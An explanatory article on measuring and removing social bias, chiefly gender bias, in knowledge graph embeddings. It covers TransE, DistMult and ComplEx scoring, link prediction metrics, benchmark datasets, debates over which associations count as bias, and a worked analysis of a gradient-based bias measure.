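# Social bias in knowledge graph embeddings, and methods for making them neutral to sensitive attributes

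## Knowledge graphs, their embeddings and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Marie Curie, profession, chemist). Even the largest graphs lack many true facts, so researchers train models to predict the missing ones. These models usually learn an embedding, a vector of numbers, for every entity and relation, and use these vectors to calculate how plausible any triple is.

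The vectors also reflect social patterns. In the first study of the subject, *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) counted 6,664 male and 280 female bankers in Wikidata, the knowledge graph that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia. A model trained on those facts uses a person's gender as evidence about whether that person is a banker. Gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality are the usual examples of sensitive attributes, characteristics that should not drive certain predictions, though researchers disagree about which predictions. Most experiments on measuring and removing this effect date from 2019 to 2023.

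### Facts as triples

Wikidata calls the head an item, the relation a property and the tail a value. Wiki Education's *Presenting facts, not context*, a training page for new editors, turns part of Marie Curie's Wikipedia biography into the triples (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist), (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist) and (Marie Curie, field of work, radioactivity). Wikidata identifies properties by codes, such as P106 for occupation and P21 for "sex or gender".

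Relations in Freebase, a collaborative database that Google owned and that went offline in 2016, are written as paths, as in the fact (Barack Obama, /people/person/nationality, United States). Its entities also have codes. For example, *Hierarchical Blockmodelling for Knowledge Graphs* (2024) identifies politicians by the code /m/0fj9f at the end of the relation /people/person/profession. A sensitive relation is one that states a sensitive attribute, such as P21 in Wikidata or /people/person/gender in Freebase.

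An ordinary embedding model receives only these codes as input, not the word "nurse" or any text about nurses, so whatever it learns about nursing and gender comes from which codes appear together in triples.

Completing the graph is the oldest use of embeddings. They can also help check a new fact before an editor adds it, and they can supply facts to language models. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, trained a single text encoder both to predict hidden words and to score triples. But when Xu and Barbosa (2018), in *Investigations on Knowledge Base Embedding for Relation Prediction and Extraction*, added embedding scores to a neural network that extracts facts from newspaper text, the gain was negligible. A gender pattern in the embeddings carries over into the applications that use them. Fisher and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a fact checker built on embeddings, which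 would accept that a man is a politician more readily than that a woman is.

### Score functions

A score function turns the vectors of a triple into one number. Let h, r and t be the vectors of the head, relation and tail, and let a dot between two vectors mean their dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates).

TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), treats a relation as a shift. Start at the head, move by r, and for a true triple you should land near the tail. The original version measures the miss as a distance, so a low value is good. Squaring the distance and multiplying it out gives

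‖h + r − t‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖r‖² + ‖t‖² − 2(h·t + r·(t − h)).

Bordes and colleagues keep every entity vector at length 1, which makes the squared lengths of h and t constant, and only the bracket then matters when entities compete for a place in a triple. The 2019 bias experiments use a shorter form in which a high score is good:

S(h, r, t) = (h + r)·t.

With entity vectors of equal length, the two forms rank the candidate tails for a given head and relation in the same order, because the term by which they differ, r·h, is the same for every candidate. They can rank candidate heads differently. In the dot-product form, the difference between two people's scores for one profession is (h₁ − h₂)·t, which doesn't include the relation vector. So if Ben scores higher than Ana for "engineer", the difference depends only on the vectors of Ana, Ben and engineer.

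DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, began with a full matrix for each relation and cut it down to its diagonal, which leaves one weight per coordinate:

S(h, r, t) = Σₖ hₖ rₖ tₖ.

The sum stays the same if h and t change places. DistMult therefore cannot tell (France, has capital, Paris) from (Paris, has capital, France).

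ComplEx repairs this with complex numbers. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, define the score as

S(h, r, t) = Re(Σₖ rₖ hₖ t̄ₖ),

where Re takes the real part and the bar flips the sign of the imaginary part. In real numbers this is a combination of four DistMult sums:

Re(r)Re(h)Re(t) + Re(r)Im(h)Im(t) + Im(r)Re(h)Im(t) − Im(r)Im(h)Re(t), added up over the coordinates.

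With a single coordinate, for example, the triple h = 1, r = i, t = i scores 1, but it scores −1 when the head and tail are swapped. If r is a real vector, swapping them doesn't change the score, which suits symmetric relations such as "married to".

### Training on true and false triples

A knowledge graph holds statements that someone took to be true. A model trained on those alone could give every statement a high score, so the trainer also has to generate false ones. *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure for doing this.

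1. Give every entity and relation a random vector, and take a batch of true triples.
2. Score each true triple with the score function.
3. For each true triple, make N false ones by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity. From (Ben, profession, engineer) might come (Ben, profession, Paris) or (Honolulu, profession, engineer).
4. Score the false triples, and pass all N + 1 scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true triple's share. If the true triple scores 1.1 and a single false one scores 0.56, the true triple's share is 0.63 and the loss is 0.46.
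5. Nudge every vector in the direction that lowers the loss, then go on to the next batch.

In dot-product TransE, each update adds a small multiple of h + r to the vector of the true tail and subtracts a small multiple of it from the vector of each false tail. It also moves the head towards the true tail and away from the false ones.

The number of false triples used for each true one varies widely. Fisher and colleagues used 1,000 in 2019, with vectors of 200 numbers, while Yang and colleagues used two. Bordes and colleagues used one, with a different loss, max(0, γ + d(true) − d(false)), where d is a triple's distance and γ is a fixed margin. Under this loss, a pair of triples stops affecting the vectors once the true triple's distance is smaller than the false one's by at least γ.

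Random swapping sometimes produces a true triple. In FB15K, a small extract of Freebase, this happens more often with men's gender triples because the dataset contains more men than women. Replacing the head of (Ben, gender, male) with a random person is quite likely to give another man, and training then lowers the score of a correct fact. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues gave this as part of the reason women's gender scores were higher than men's in their model.

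### Link prediction, hits@k and MRR

Link prediction fills in the missing entity in an incomplete triple such as (Ana, profession, ?) or (?, profession, engineer). The model scores every entity in the graph as a candidate and ranks them by score, relying on regularities in the graph. In an example from *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (Toutanova and Chen, 2015), a model could predict Barack Obama's nationality from two other triples, one giving Honolulu as his place of birth and one placing Honolulu in the United States.

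To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples during training and check where the correct answer ranks in the sorted list. They normally remove the other correct answers first, so that the model isn't penalized for ranking them higher. For example, Curie was both a physicist and a chemist, so a model that ranks "physicist" above the held-back answer "chemist" has made no mistake. Bordes and colleagues call ranks computed after this removal "filtered" and ranks computed without it "raw".

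Hits@k is the share of test cases in which the right answer is among the top k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a perfect score is 1. If the right answers to three questions rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.533, hits@1 is one third and hits@10 is 1. If the last answer falls from 10th to 1,000th, the MRR only drops to 0.500, while hits@10 drops to two thirds. MRR depends mostly on how many right answers rank at or near the top, and changes little with how low the others rank.

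MRR values from different papers are not comparable. Yang and colleagues reported an MRR of 0.32 for TransE on FB15K, while Fisher and colleagues reported 0.680 in their 2020 paper. The 2020 test left out the sensitive relations, but those make up only about 2% of triples, so most of the gap must come from how the two groups trained and tested. On the larger graphs, Fisher and colleagues also ranked each right answer against 50,000 random entities, which is easier than ranking it against millions. The loss in MRR from a debiasing method, meaning any change to the data, the training or the vectors that is meant to reduce a measured bias, can therefore be measured only against an untreated model trained and tested in the same way. The choice of score function has a fairly small effect. On Wikidata5M, Wang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.253 for both TransE and DistMult and 0.281 for ComplEx.

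### The datasets

A handful of graphs recur throughout the literature. Four are extracts of Freebase, whose facts stopped changing when the site closed.

| Dataset | Entities | Relations | Triples | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 14,951 | 1,345 | 592,213 | Bordes and colleagues |
| FB15K-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 310,116 | Toutanova and Chen |
| FB3M | 3 million | 6,600 | 24 million | Fisher and colleagues, 2020 |
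| FB5M | 4,904,397 | 7,523 | 22,441,880 | *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) |
| Wikidata, as filtered for the 2020 experiments | 20 million | 1,100 | 283 million | Fisher and colleagues, 2020 |
| Wikidata5M | 4,594,485 | 822 | 20,624,575 | Wang and colleagues |

FB15K is the classic small benchmark. Bordes and colleagues built it from entities with at least 100 mentions in Freebase. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020) reports that it leans heavily towards films, actors, awards and sport. Its people are thus mostly celebrities, so the gender split that papers report for occupations in FB15K may not reflect the wider population.

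FB15K also has a technical flaw in that many of its relations are near copies or reversals of one another. For 81% of its test triples, the training data already contain a direct link between the same two entities. Toutanova and Chen showed that a model with no embeddings, which only looked up such links, scored an MRR of 0.779, compared with 0.555 for DistMult. They removed the redundant relations to create FB15K-237, which is still widely used for link prediction, as the survey *Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2025) notes.

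Xu and Barbosa introduced FB3M, which holds the 3 million Freebase entities with the most relations to others. FB5M began as a store of facts for answering simple questions and was later used to measure bias. Wikidata5M comes from a July 2019 copy of Wikidata and pairs each entity with the opening section of its Wikipedia article. A third of its entities are humans.

The full Wikidata keeps changing because anyone can edit it. Roughly 70% of the people in it are men and 20% are women, according to figures collected in the survey *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022). Fewer than 1% have another gender, and Wikidata records no gender for the remaining tenth or so. DBpedia, whose triples come from the information boxes on Wikipedia pages, mostly covers the Western and industrialised world.

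### How gender enters an occupation prediction

In a toy graph, each entity and relation has a vector of two numbers, and the score function is dot-product TransE. Ana is (−0.6, 0.5) and Ben is (0.6, 0.5). Male is (1, 0.2) and female is (−1, 0.2). Engineer is (0.5, 1) and nurse is (−0.4, 1). The profession relation is (0, 0.3) and the gender relation is (0, 0).

The model gets their genders right. Ana scores 0.7 for female and −0.5 for male, and Ben the reverse. To predict an occupation, add the profession relation to the person and take the dot product with each candidate:

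| Person | Person + profession relation | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04 |
| Ben | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | −0.24 + 0.8 = 0.56 |

Ana and Ben differ in nothing but the first coordinate, the one that separates male from female. The second coordinate adds 0.8 to every score in the table. All of the difference between 0.5 and 1.1 for engineer therefore comes from gender, and so does the difference between 1.04 and 0.56 for nurse. Squared distance, where low is good, gives the same verdict: Ana lies 1.25 from engineer and 0.08 from nurse, Ben 0.05 and 1.04. (Move both people to 0 on the first coordinate and their scores become equal, which is roughly what a neutral embedding aims at.)

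Ordinary training should produce vectors like these. TransE uses the same vector for a person in every relation, so information from the gender triples is still in that vector when the model predicts a profession. A training step on the true triple (Ana, gender, female) and the false triple (Ana, gender, male) moves Ana in the direction from male to female, which is straight left in this space. Ben's gender triple moves him to the right. Fisher and colleagues describe this mechanism in their 2020 paper. They do not object to the model learning a person's gender, since the graph contains that information.

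Each true profession triple that ends in "engineer" adds a little of that person's position to the engineer vector. Wikidata had 27,333 male and 1,124 female engineers in the 2019 count, so 96% of the additions come from men. If every man were at 0.6 and every woman at −0.6, the average engineer would be at 0.55 and the average nurse, with 212 men and 1,896 women, at −0.48. These averages are close to the toy values of 0.5 and −0.4.

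This arithmetic is rough, because the false triples pull the engineer vector the other way. A random person swapped in as the head of an engineer triple is usually a man, and the training step then subtracts some of his position from the engineer vector. The effect should therefore depend on how a profession's share of men compares with the share in the whole graph. In Wikidata, men make up about 78% of the people with a recorded gender, so by this reasoning a profession with equal numbers of men and women would lean female. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and the direction from female to male involves many of them, so the effect can't be read from a single number as it can here.

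Suppose Ana is an engineer but the graph lacks that triple. If engineer and nurse are the only candidates, the correct answer ranks second for her, which gives a reciprocal rank of 0.5. For Ben, whose engineer triple is also missing, the correct answer ranks first.

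## Which associations count as social bias

In the toy graph, gender alone pushes "engineer" below "nurse" in Ana's ranking, which most people would call unfair. The same arithmetic would push "nun" down Ben's ranking, and hardly anyone would mind. The vectors don't distinguish unfair associations from acceptable ones, so people have to decide which are which. People also use the word "bias" for at least four different things.

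### Four meanings of "bias"

A skew in a knowledge graph can reflect a real difference between groups. Every US president so far has been a man, so a graph that lists only men as US presidents is accurate.

A graph's record is skewed when it covers some people or places more fully than others. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, plotted the locations of more than a million entities from the English DBpedia against population density. The entities clustered where people live in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but not across large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. Other language editions of DBpedia showed much the same pattern.

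These two skews are hard to separate in practice. Women make up 4% of the bankers in the 2019 Wikidata count, partly because few women became bankers and perhaps partly because editors wrote fewer entries about those who did. The graph alone isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

For embeddings, a stereotype is a group pattern that a model applies to an individual. The pattern may be accurate. Kraft and Usbeck describe a model that infers from the all-male list of presidents that a woman cannot become one, although US law allows it. Ana's case is milder. A random woman in Wikidata is less likely to be an engineer than a random man, but Ana is an engineer, and her score is lower because of other people's careers.

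Popularity bias is a correlation between an entity's degree (the number of links it has) and the accuracy of predictions about it. *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Arduini, Noci and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea from research on recommender systems, which tend to promote blockbusters over obscure items.

Arduini and colleagues first tested node2vec, a method for networks whose links have no labels. It takes random walks from node to node and learns vectors from the sequences of nodes visited. Their network had 198,110 links, each joining two astrophysicists who had written a paper together, and a classifier predicted whether two people were co-authors. It was more accurate for people with few co-authors. They attributed this to node2vec taking the same number of walks from every node, which covers a small neighbourhood more thoroughly than a large one. They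 did not explain why accuracy also dipped and then rose again at around 700 links.

Their second test used about 200,000 DBpedia triples on people from the United States and TransH, a variant of TransE that gives an entity a different position for each relation. Accuracy rose with degree, which Arduini and colleagues describe as the opposite trend. But the two results aren't comparable, because the classifier in the DBpedia test was a probe that guessed a person's gender from the embedding. Its rising accuracy means that the vectors of well-connected people reveal more about their gender, but doesn't show that the model predicts missing facts about them better.

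Popularity bias becomes a social bias only if degree differs between groups. If women's entries had fewer triples than men's, a model that did badly on entries with few triples would do worse for women even without using gender.

### Hard cases

In 2019, Fisher and colleagues nudged every person's vector in a Wikidata model towards "male" and away from "female", and recorded how much each profession's score rose on average. They then did the reverse. Some of the results:

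| Profession | Men | Women | Leans | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | 8 | 1,754 | female | 0.174 |
| Baritone | 44 | 0 | male | 0.132 |
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | male | 0.121 |
| Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | female | 0.108 |
| Priest | 21,781 | 270 | male | 0.089 |

Nun and baritone top their respective lists. Fisher and colleagues treat nun as female by definition and baritone, which is strictly a vocal range, as potentially male by definition. They want banker and nurse to be neutral. But banker scores higher than princess (0.118), which is female by definition, so no cut-off on this scale would separate definitions from stereotypes. Priest is harder still to classify, because the Catholic Church ordains only men while many Protestant churches also ordain women.

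Janowicz and colleagues extracted data on popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia and ran AMIE+, a program that searches a graph for general rules. It returned three rules with very high confidence: a pope is male, a US five-star general is male, and a US president is male. All three fit the data, but only the rule about presidents is a problem, because it could lead a question-answering system to suggest that only men can hold the office. The rule about popes follows from the definition of the office, and the rule about generals is harmless because the rank is no longer in use.

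Linguists distinguish words whose meaning includes gender, such as "woman", from words with a stereotypical gender, such as "nurse". Models may not separate the two. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found a large overlap between the internal components that handle each kind in two language models, Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b. Switching off the neurons most responsible for gender stereotypes also damaged the models' ability to match "woman" with "she". The paper did not study graph embeddings, but the toy graph has the same problem, because its one gender coordinate would have to represent both the defined gender of nun and the stereotypical gender of nurse.

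Deciding which associations count as social bias is also a problem for attributes other than gender, such as the position someone plays on a team. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, trained a classifier to predict professions from Wikidata5M embeddings and measured how much its predictions varied with each of a person's other attributes. Team position had by far the largest effect, scoring between 1.11 and 1.26 across four embedding models, while given name scored between 0.51 and 0.63. Someone who plays as a goalkeeper is an athlete, so Keidar and colleagues suggest leaving position alone and removing the influence of given name, which shouldn't normally affect anyone's occupation. Kraft and Usbeck later reported the result for team position as gender bias, but the score measures how much the predictions depend on the position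 itself.

Keidar and colleagues also computed a second score, which compares the classifier's accuracy across groups, and argued that it supports their choice because it is low for position. But in their own results, position scores higher than given name in three of the four models. The reason for treating the two differently is a judgement about what ought to influence a career, which neither score provides.

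### Who decides

In 2019, Fisher and colleagues declined to list the professions that may legitimately vary with gender or religion, saying that the answer depends on the user and the application. A year later they needed such a list for their debiasing method, so they wrote a whitelist, which they described as only indicative.

Janowicz and colleagues had already noted this difficulty in 2018. They called for research on debiasing knowledge graphs, but warned that debiasing is "not a neutral task" because it rests on social norms, which may differ between countries. They also warned that methods for removing unwanted associations could be used for censorship and manipulation. They asked whether the field wants to debias at all and who would get a say in how.

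Keidar and colleagues replied that a researcher who picks the relations to debias by hand brings in their own prejudices and may overlook a less obvious relation, such as given name. They propose scoring every relation first and then letting the practitioner choose. This makes the choice better informed, but it still depends on the practitioner's norms, as the case of team position shows. They accept that the right choice depends on the use. They would remove gender from a system that answers questions about historical figures but keep it in medical data, where it can help with diagnosis.

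Kraft and Usbeck argue instead that leaving a graph alone isn't neutral either. Statistical inference is one of the main uses of these graphs, and inferences from a record of past inequality risk perpetuating it. They want to base inference on the world as it should be. This answers the objection that debiasing departs from the facts, but leaves open who decides how the world should be.

The worry about censorship applies more to methods that delete triples, which remove facts for every reader of the graph, than to methods that change only the vectors, which leave (Ana, gender, female) in place and affect only predictions. Even so, whoever trains the vectors makes a choice that users may never see. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers built by questioning the language model GPT-4.1. The audit found what it calls "selective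 gender debiasing", which carries over to anyone who uses GPTKB as a source of facts. GPTKB had more female gender assertions and professions, but the pattern reversed for non-English-speaking countries and gender-neutral professions.

### How bias enters a graph, stage by stage

Many people shape a knowledge graph before anyone considers debiasing it. Kraft and Usbeck reviewed 18 papers and traced where this shaping happens.

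Social bias begins with the volunteers who write the facts. Most Wikipedia authors are white men, and women face higher barriers to getting a biography there. Contributors can also disagree about what is true. In a 2019 experiment by Gianluca Demartini, crowd workers gave conflicting answers about whether Catalonia is part of Spain.

A graph's ontology is the set of rules about which types of entity and relation it allows. Its designers decide how many spouses a person can have, whether to record skin colour, and whether a given person counts as a terrorist or a protester. In one medical case, gaps in the ontology led to under-reporting of incidents that involved race.

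Software that extracts facts from text adds errors of its own. CoreNLP, which finds names in sentences, made more mistakes with women's names than with men's in a test on 139 years of US census data. Several systems did worse on non-white names. Another program, OpenNRE, identified the "spouse" relation more reliably for men, even though more of the women in the dataset had that relation. The texts also represent life unevenly, because writers tend to report what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. This probably helps explain why "researcher" was the most frequent occupation in one count, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers.

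Embedding models learn these patterns and sometimes exaggerate them. Good embeddings are expensive to train, so developers tend to train them once and reuse them in many systems, and the patterns can last for years.

Kraft and Usbeck identify points where bias may enter. The studies they draw on covered different graphs and programs, and none traced a single bias from a volunteer's edit to a wrong prediction, so their account can't show which stage matters most.

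### Predicted harms, and who has tested them

Researchers usually justify work on embedding bias by the harm that biased embeddings could do in applications, but an embedding's bias score is weak evidence of that harm. Kraft and Usbeck cite research showing that an application can be biased whether or not its embeddings score as biased. They recommend testing the application itself, which few people have done.

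Knowledge base completion, which means filling in the graph's missing facts, has the best evidence. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues predicted that a model would be worse at finding a female banker's profession than a male banker's. Das, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, tested this kind of harm on Wikidata entries for people from 21 countries and regions. For each occupation they hid the occupation triples of half the people who had it, trained embeddings on the rest, and trained a classifier to say whether a given person had the occupation. The share of true occupations that it recognised, averaged over occupations and places, was:

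| Embedding model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The prediction holds clearly for GeKC, the newest of the four models, and modestly for TransE, but the other two show little or no gap. The task was easier than ordinary link prediction because the classifier only had to judge cases right or wrong, with equal numbers of each, instead of ranking every entity in the graph.

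The averages hide differences between richer and poorer countries. Occupations such as diplomat and photographer came out as male-biased in richer countries and female-biased in poorer ones, while basketball player and swimmer showed the reverse. *Diversity matters* (2023) had already suggested that bias might vary across social and geographic boundaries. The pattern gives some support to the warning from Janowicz and colleagues that a single set of norms won't fit every country. But Das and colleagues go too far when they read it as showing which jobs men and women do in each region, because "male-biased" here means only that the classifier recognised men in that job more reliably. They also included occupations with as few as two men and two women, so some of these labels rest on a handful of people.

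Fisher and colleagues gave the example of fact checking in 2019. No direct test of it seems to have appeared by the end of 2026, so it remains a plausible prediction.

Search is in much the same position. Janowicz and colleagues worried about systems that recommend careers by gender. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) argues that search engines and graphs show biased content as it is, while language models can amplify it, but offers no experiment. The nearest test, *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), changed only the demographic details in queries to systems that look up documents before a language model answers. In 28.52% of cases, the change led to unfair differences in what the system retrieved, with race having the largest effect. This shows that retrieval can be sensitive to irrelevant personal details, but because those systems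 searched text, it doesn't show that graph embeddings cause the problem.

The last predicted harm is that language models fed with graph data will inherit its biases. The recent experiments here also use text, and their results differ. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that giving language models retrieved documents reduced bias across more than 13 types. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that retrieving stereotyped documents amplified bias in all 16 models it tested. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the collection the documents come from. A politically balanced collection reduced bias in strongly biased models, while a collection weighted towards men increased gender bias. If graph data has the same effect as text, Wikidata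 would also increase gender bias, because a large majority of the people in it are men. Nobody seems to have tested this with triples or graph embeddings.

### The limits of the categories

All of these measurements depend on the graph's own labels. In FB15K, only two genders have a significant number of people, and every study of bias in graph embeddings that Kraft and Usbeck reviewed treated gender as binary. Das and colleagues did the same in 2025, because Wikidata lists very few people with any other gender. In *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual graph that uses Wikidata's gender property, only 1% of the people with a recorded gender fall under "other or unknown". It is hard to calculate a reliable average for so few people, so a method can pass every published test without anyone knowing how it treats non-binary people. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that giving people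 a fixed gender label is questionable, and that any measure based on the graph has the same problem.

Some datasets don't record the sensitive attribute. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, wanted to study bias in occupation predictions but found no gender information in the DBpedia and YAGO data, so he divided people into Western and non-Western nationalities instead. That division is very coarse and addresses a different question. Only 3,257 of the 152,035 people in his DBpedia graph had both a nationality group and one of the occupation labels he used, so a fairness score for that graph describes about 2% of its people.

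Ethnicity labels are sparse and contested. In 2019 Wikidata listed 16,280 people as African American and 1,588 as Jewish, both tiny fractions of the real groups. A person can also be both, and "Jewish" can name a religion as well as an ethnicity. Fisher and colleagues compared the two as values of one attribute and found that the embeddings associated "publisher" with Jewish people, even though the graph had 18 African American publishers and only 16 Jewish ones. They took this as a bias that simple counts would miss. Group size explains the association, since about 1% of the people labelled Jewish were publishers, compared with about 0.1% of those labelled African American. But those percentages depend on whom Wikidata's editors chose to label. If editors recorded Jewish ethnicity more readily for writers and publishers than for electricians, the association would reflect those choices and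 not the careers of Jewish people.

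## How far a person's sensitive attribute changes a predicted fact

The scores quoted above, such as 0.121 for banker and 0.174 for nun, use one definition of bias. An occupation such as engineer counts as biased towards men if the triple (Ana, profession, engineer) would score as more plausible with Ana changed to a man and otherwise the same. The size of the bias is the change in the triple's score. Fisher and colleagues proposed the first measure of this kind in 2019, after rejecting two simpler ones.

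### Why distances and single pairs fail

Researchers usually look for bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test. It compares a word's cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two vectors) from a set of male words with its distance from a set of female words. Science words are closer to the male set, and art words are closer to the female set.

Fisher and colleagues argued that the distance between a person and an occupation is misleading in a knowledge graph, because a model combines the person's vector with the relation before predicting an occupation. A person can lie closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" and still end up next to "doctor" once TransE adds the profession relation. The problem gets worse with models such as ComplEx, which do more than shift the vector. The argument is sound when comparing two occupations for one person. It is weaker when comparing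 two people for the same occupation, because the relation vector then cancels out in dot-product TransE.

Another test subtracted a woman's score for each occupation from a man's, using Barack and Michelle Obama in a TransE model of Wikidata. The results made little sense. The occupations where Barack Obama's score was higher by the most included zoologist, supervillain and ballet dancer, though Wikidata has more female ballet dancers than male ones. Michelle Obama scored higher for lawyer, which has 55,205 men and 5,691 women, and for military commander, which has 1,077 men and no women.

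When the comparison used Donald and Melania Trump, only three of the top 20 "male" occupations matched the Obama list (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist), and only one of the top 20 "female" ones did (editor). Melania Trump's list included "slovenist", a scholar of Slovene, which probably has more to do with her coming from Slovenia than with her gender. The gap between two people's scores depends on all the differences between their vectors, not just those related to gender.

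Averaging over many couples would remove most of that noise, but Fisher and colleagues rejected this too, because they wanted to know whether the model raises a person's score purely because he is a man. All the military commanders in Wikidata are men, so the average man would score higher for that occupation because the model had learned who the commanders are.

### The one-step measure

Their solution starts from an embedding model trained in the ordinary way and changes one person's vector at a time.

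1. Take a person, say Ana, and subtract the score of (Ana, gender, female) from the score of (Ana, gender, male). Call this the gender gap.
2. Find the gradient of the gap, which is the direction in which a small move of Ana's vector raises the gap fastest.
3. Move Ana's vector one step in that direction. The step is the gradient times a small number α, which was 0.01 in all their experiments.
4. Score (Ana, profession, banker) again and subtract the old score. Do the same for every other occupation.
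5. Repeat this for every person in the graph. The average change for an occupation is its bias score.

Swapping "male" and "female" in the first step finds the occupations that lean female. The procedure doesn't change the training data or the training process, so it works on embeddings that someone else has trained.

Fisher and colleagues applied it to Wikidata with dot-product TransE and to FB3M with ComplEx, because training ComplEx on all of Wikidata cost too much. They ignored occupations with fewer than 20 people. A selection of the results:

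| Graph and model | Occupation | Men | Women | Leans | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, TransE | Banker | 6,664 | 280 | male | 0.121 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Engineer | 27,333 | 1,124 | male | 0.103 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Military leader | 5,029 | 33 | male | 0.093 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Homekeeper | 1 | 322 | female | 0.120 |
| Wikidata, TransE | Activist | 1,344 | 2,102 | female | 0.110 |
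| FB3M, ComplEx | Trumpeter | 346 | 6 | male | 0.161 |
| FB3M, ComplEx | Statistician | 205 | 3 | male | 0.103 |
| FB3M, ComplEx | Nurse | 20 | 185 | female | 0.152 |
| FB3M, ComplEx | Memoirist | 35 | 30 | female | 0.148 |

The scores follow the counts only loosely. Banker scores higher than military leader, although the military leaders are more uniformly male. Activist, with 61% women, scores slightly higher than nurse, which has 90% women and scores 0.108 in Wikidata. Fisher and colleagues called the correlation with the counts strong but gave no figure for it. They attributed the exceptions to the many other links in the graph. They published only the top 20 occupations in each direction, so it is hard to say how large a score an ordinary, fairly balanced occupation gets.

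They also trained TransE on FB3M, which allows a comparison of two models on the same graph. The female top 20 lists share 12 occupations, the male lists only four. Nurse scores 0.152 with ComplEx and 0.075 with TransE, so a score means little outside its own model. (The appendix prints some of the TransE counts in the wrong columns, giving "gravure idol", a kind of Japanese swimsuit model, 62 men and no women.)

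The same procedure works for any two values of an attribute. Fisher and colleagues compared Catholicism with Islam in Wikidata. Catholic priest leaned furthest towards Catholicism (0.361), and editor also ranked high (0.261, with 117 Catholics and 18 Muslims). Muhaddith, a scholar of the sayings of Muhammad, leaned furthest towards Islam (0.240), and record producer (0.122) and terrorist (0.066) also leaned towards Islam. In FB3M, however, editor leaned slightly towards Islam (0.032), although the graph has 37 Catholic editors and 11 Muslim ones.

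Results for small groups are stranger. In Wikidata, the occupation "restaurateur" leaned Jewish rather than African American, even though the graph had one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones. Group size explained a similar result for "publisher", but it can't explain this one, because the occupation is about twice as common among people labelled African American as among those labelled Jewish. The vector for "restaurateur" comes from every restaurateur in the graph, including those with no recorded ethnicity, so the score and the counts are based on different sets of people.

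Nationality has hundreds of values. Researchers can compare one country with the average of all the others, but the result depends heavily on which others they include. Fisher and colleagues therefore compared only two nationalities at a time.

### What the measure reduces to

For dot-product TransE the five steps collapse into a single multiplication. Let h be the person's vector, g the gender relation, q the profession relation, m and f the vectors for male and female, and o the occupation. The gender gap is

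(h + g)·m − (h + g)·f = (h + g)·(m − f).

Its gradient with respect to h is m − f, so the step moves the person to h + α(m − f). The change in the occupation's score is then

(h + α(m − f) + q)·o − (h + q)·o = α(m − f)·o.

The change in score doesn't depend on the person's vector or on either relation, so it is the same for Ana, Ben and everyone else. In the toy graph m − f is (2, 0), so with α = 0.01 the score for engineer, at (0.5, 1), rises by 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.01. The score for nurse, at (−0.4, 1), falls by 0.008.

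With this score function, averaging over all the people in Wikidata therefore gives the same result as using a single person. Fisher and colleagues presented the average as an advantage because the result doesn't depend on which people the researcher picks. The list of female occupations is also redundant, since swapping male and female only reverses the sign. For example, nun's score of 0.174 on the female list is −0.174 on the male one.

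The ComplEx score is also linear in the person's vector, and the change is α Re(Σₖ ḡₖ qₖ (mₖ − fₖ) ōₖ), where the bar again flips the sign of the imaginary part. The change now depends on the relations, but still not on the person.

In dot-product TransE, the measure is close to the word-embedding test that Fisher and colleagues rejected. If every vector had length 1, α(m − f)·o would be α times the difference between two cosines, and no score could exceed 0.02. The published scores go up to 0.361, so the vectors must be longer than 1, and an occupation with a long vector gets a higher score than one with a short vector pointing the same way. Projection methods also use the product (m − f)·o when they try to remove gender from occupation vectors.

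The size of a score is also hard to interpret. In the toy graph, a step of 0.01 moves Ana a sixtieth of the way to Ben's position, so 60 steps cover the full gap of 0.6 between their scores for engineer. For the real Wikidata model, nobody has reported how many steps separate a typical woman from a typical man. Readers can use the measure to rank occupations by gender, but not to work out how far a woman's missing "banker" triple would rise in a link prediction ranking if she were a man.

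#### Squared distance brings the person back

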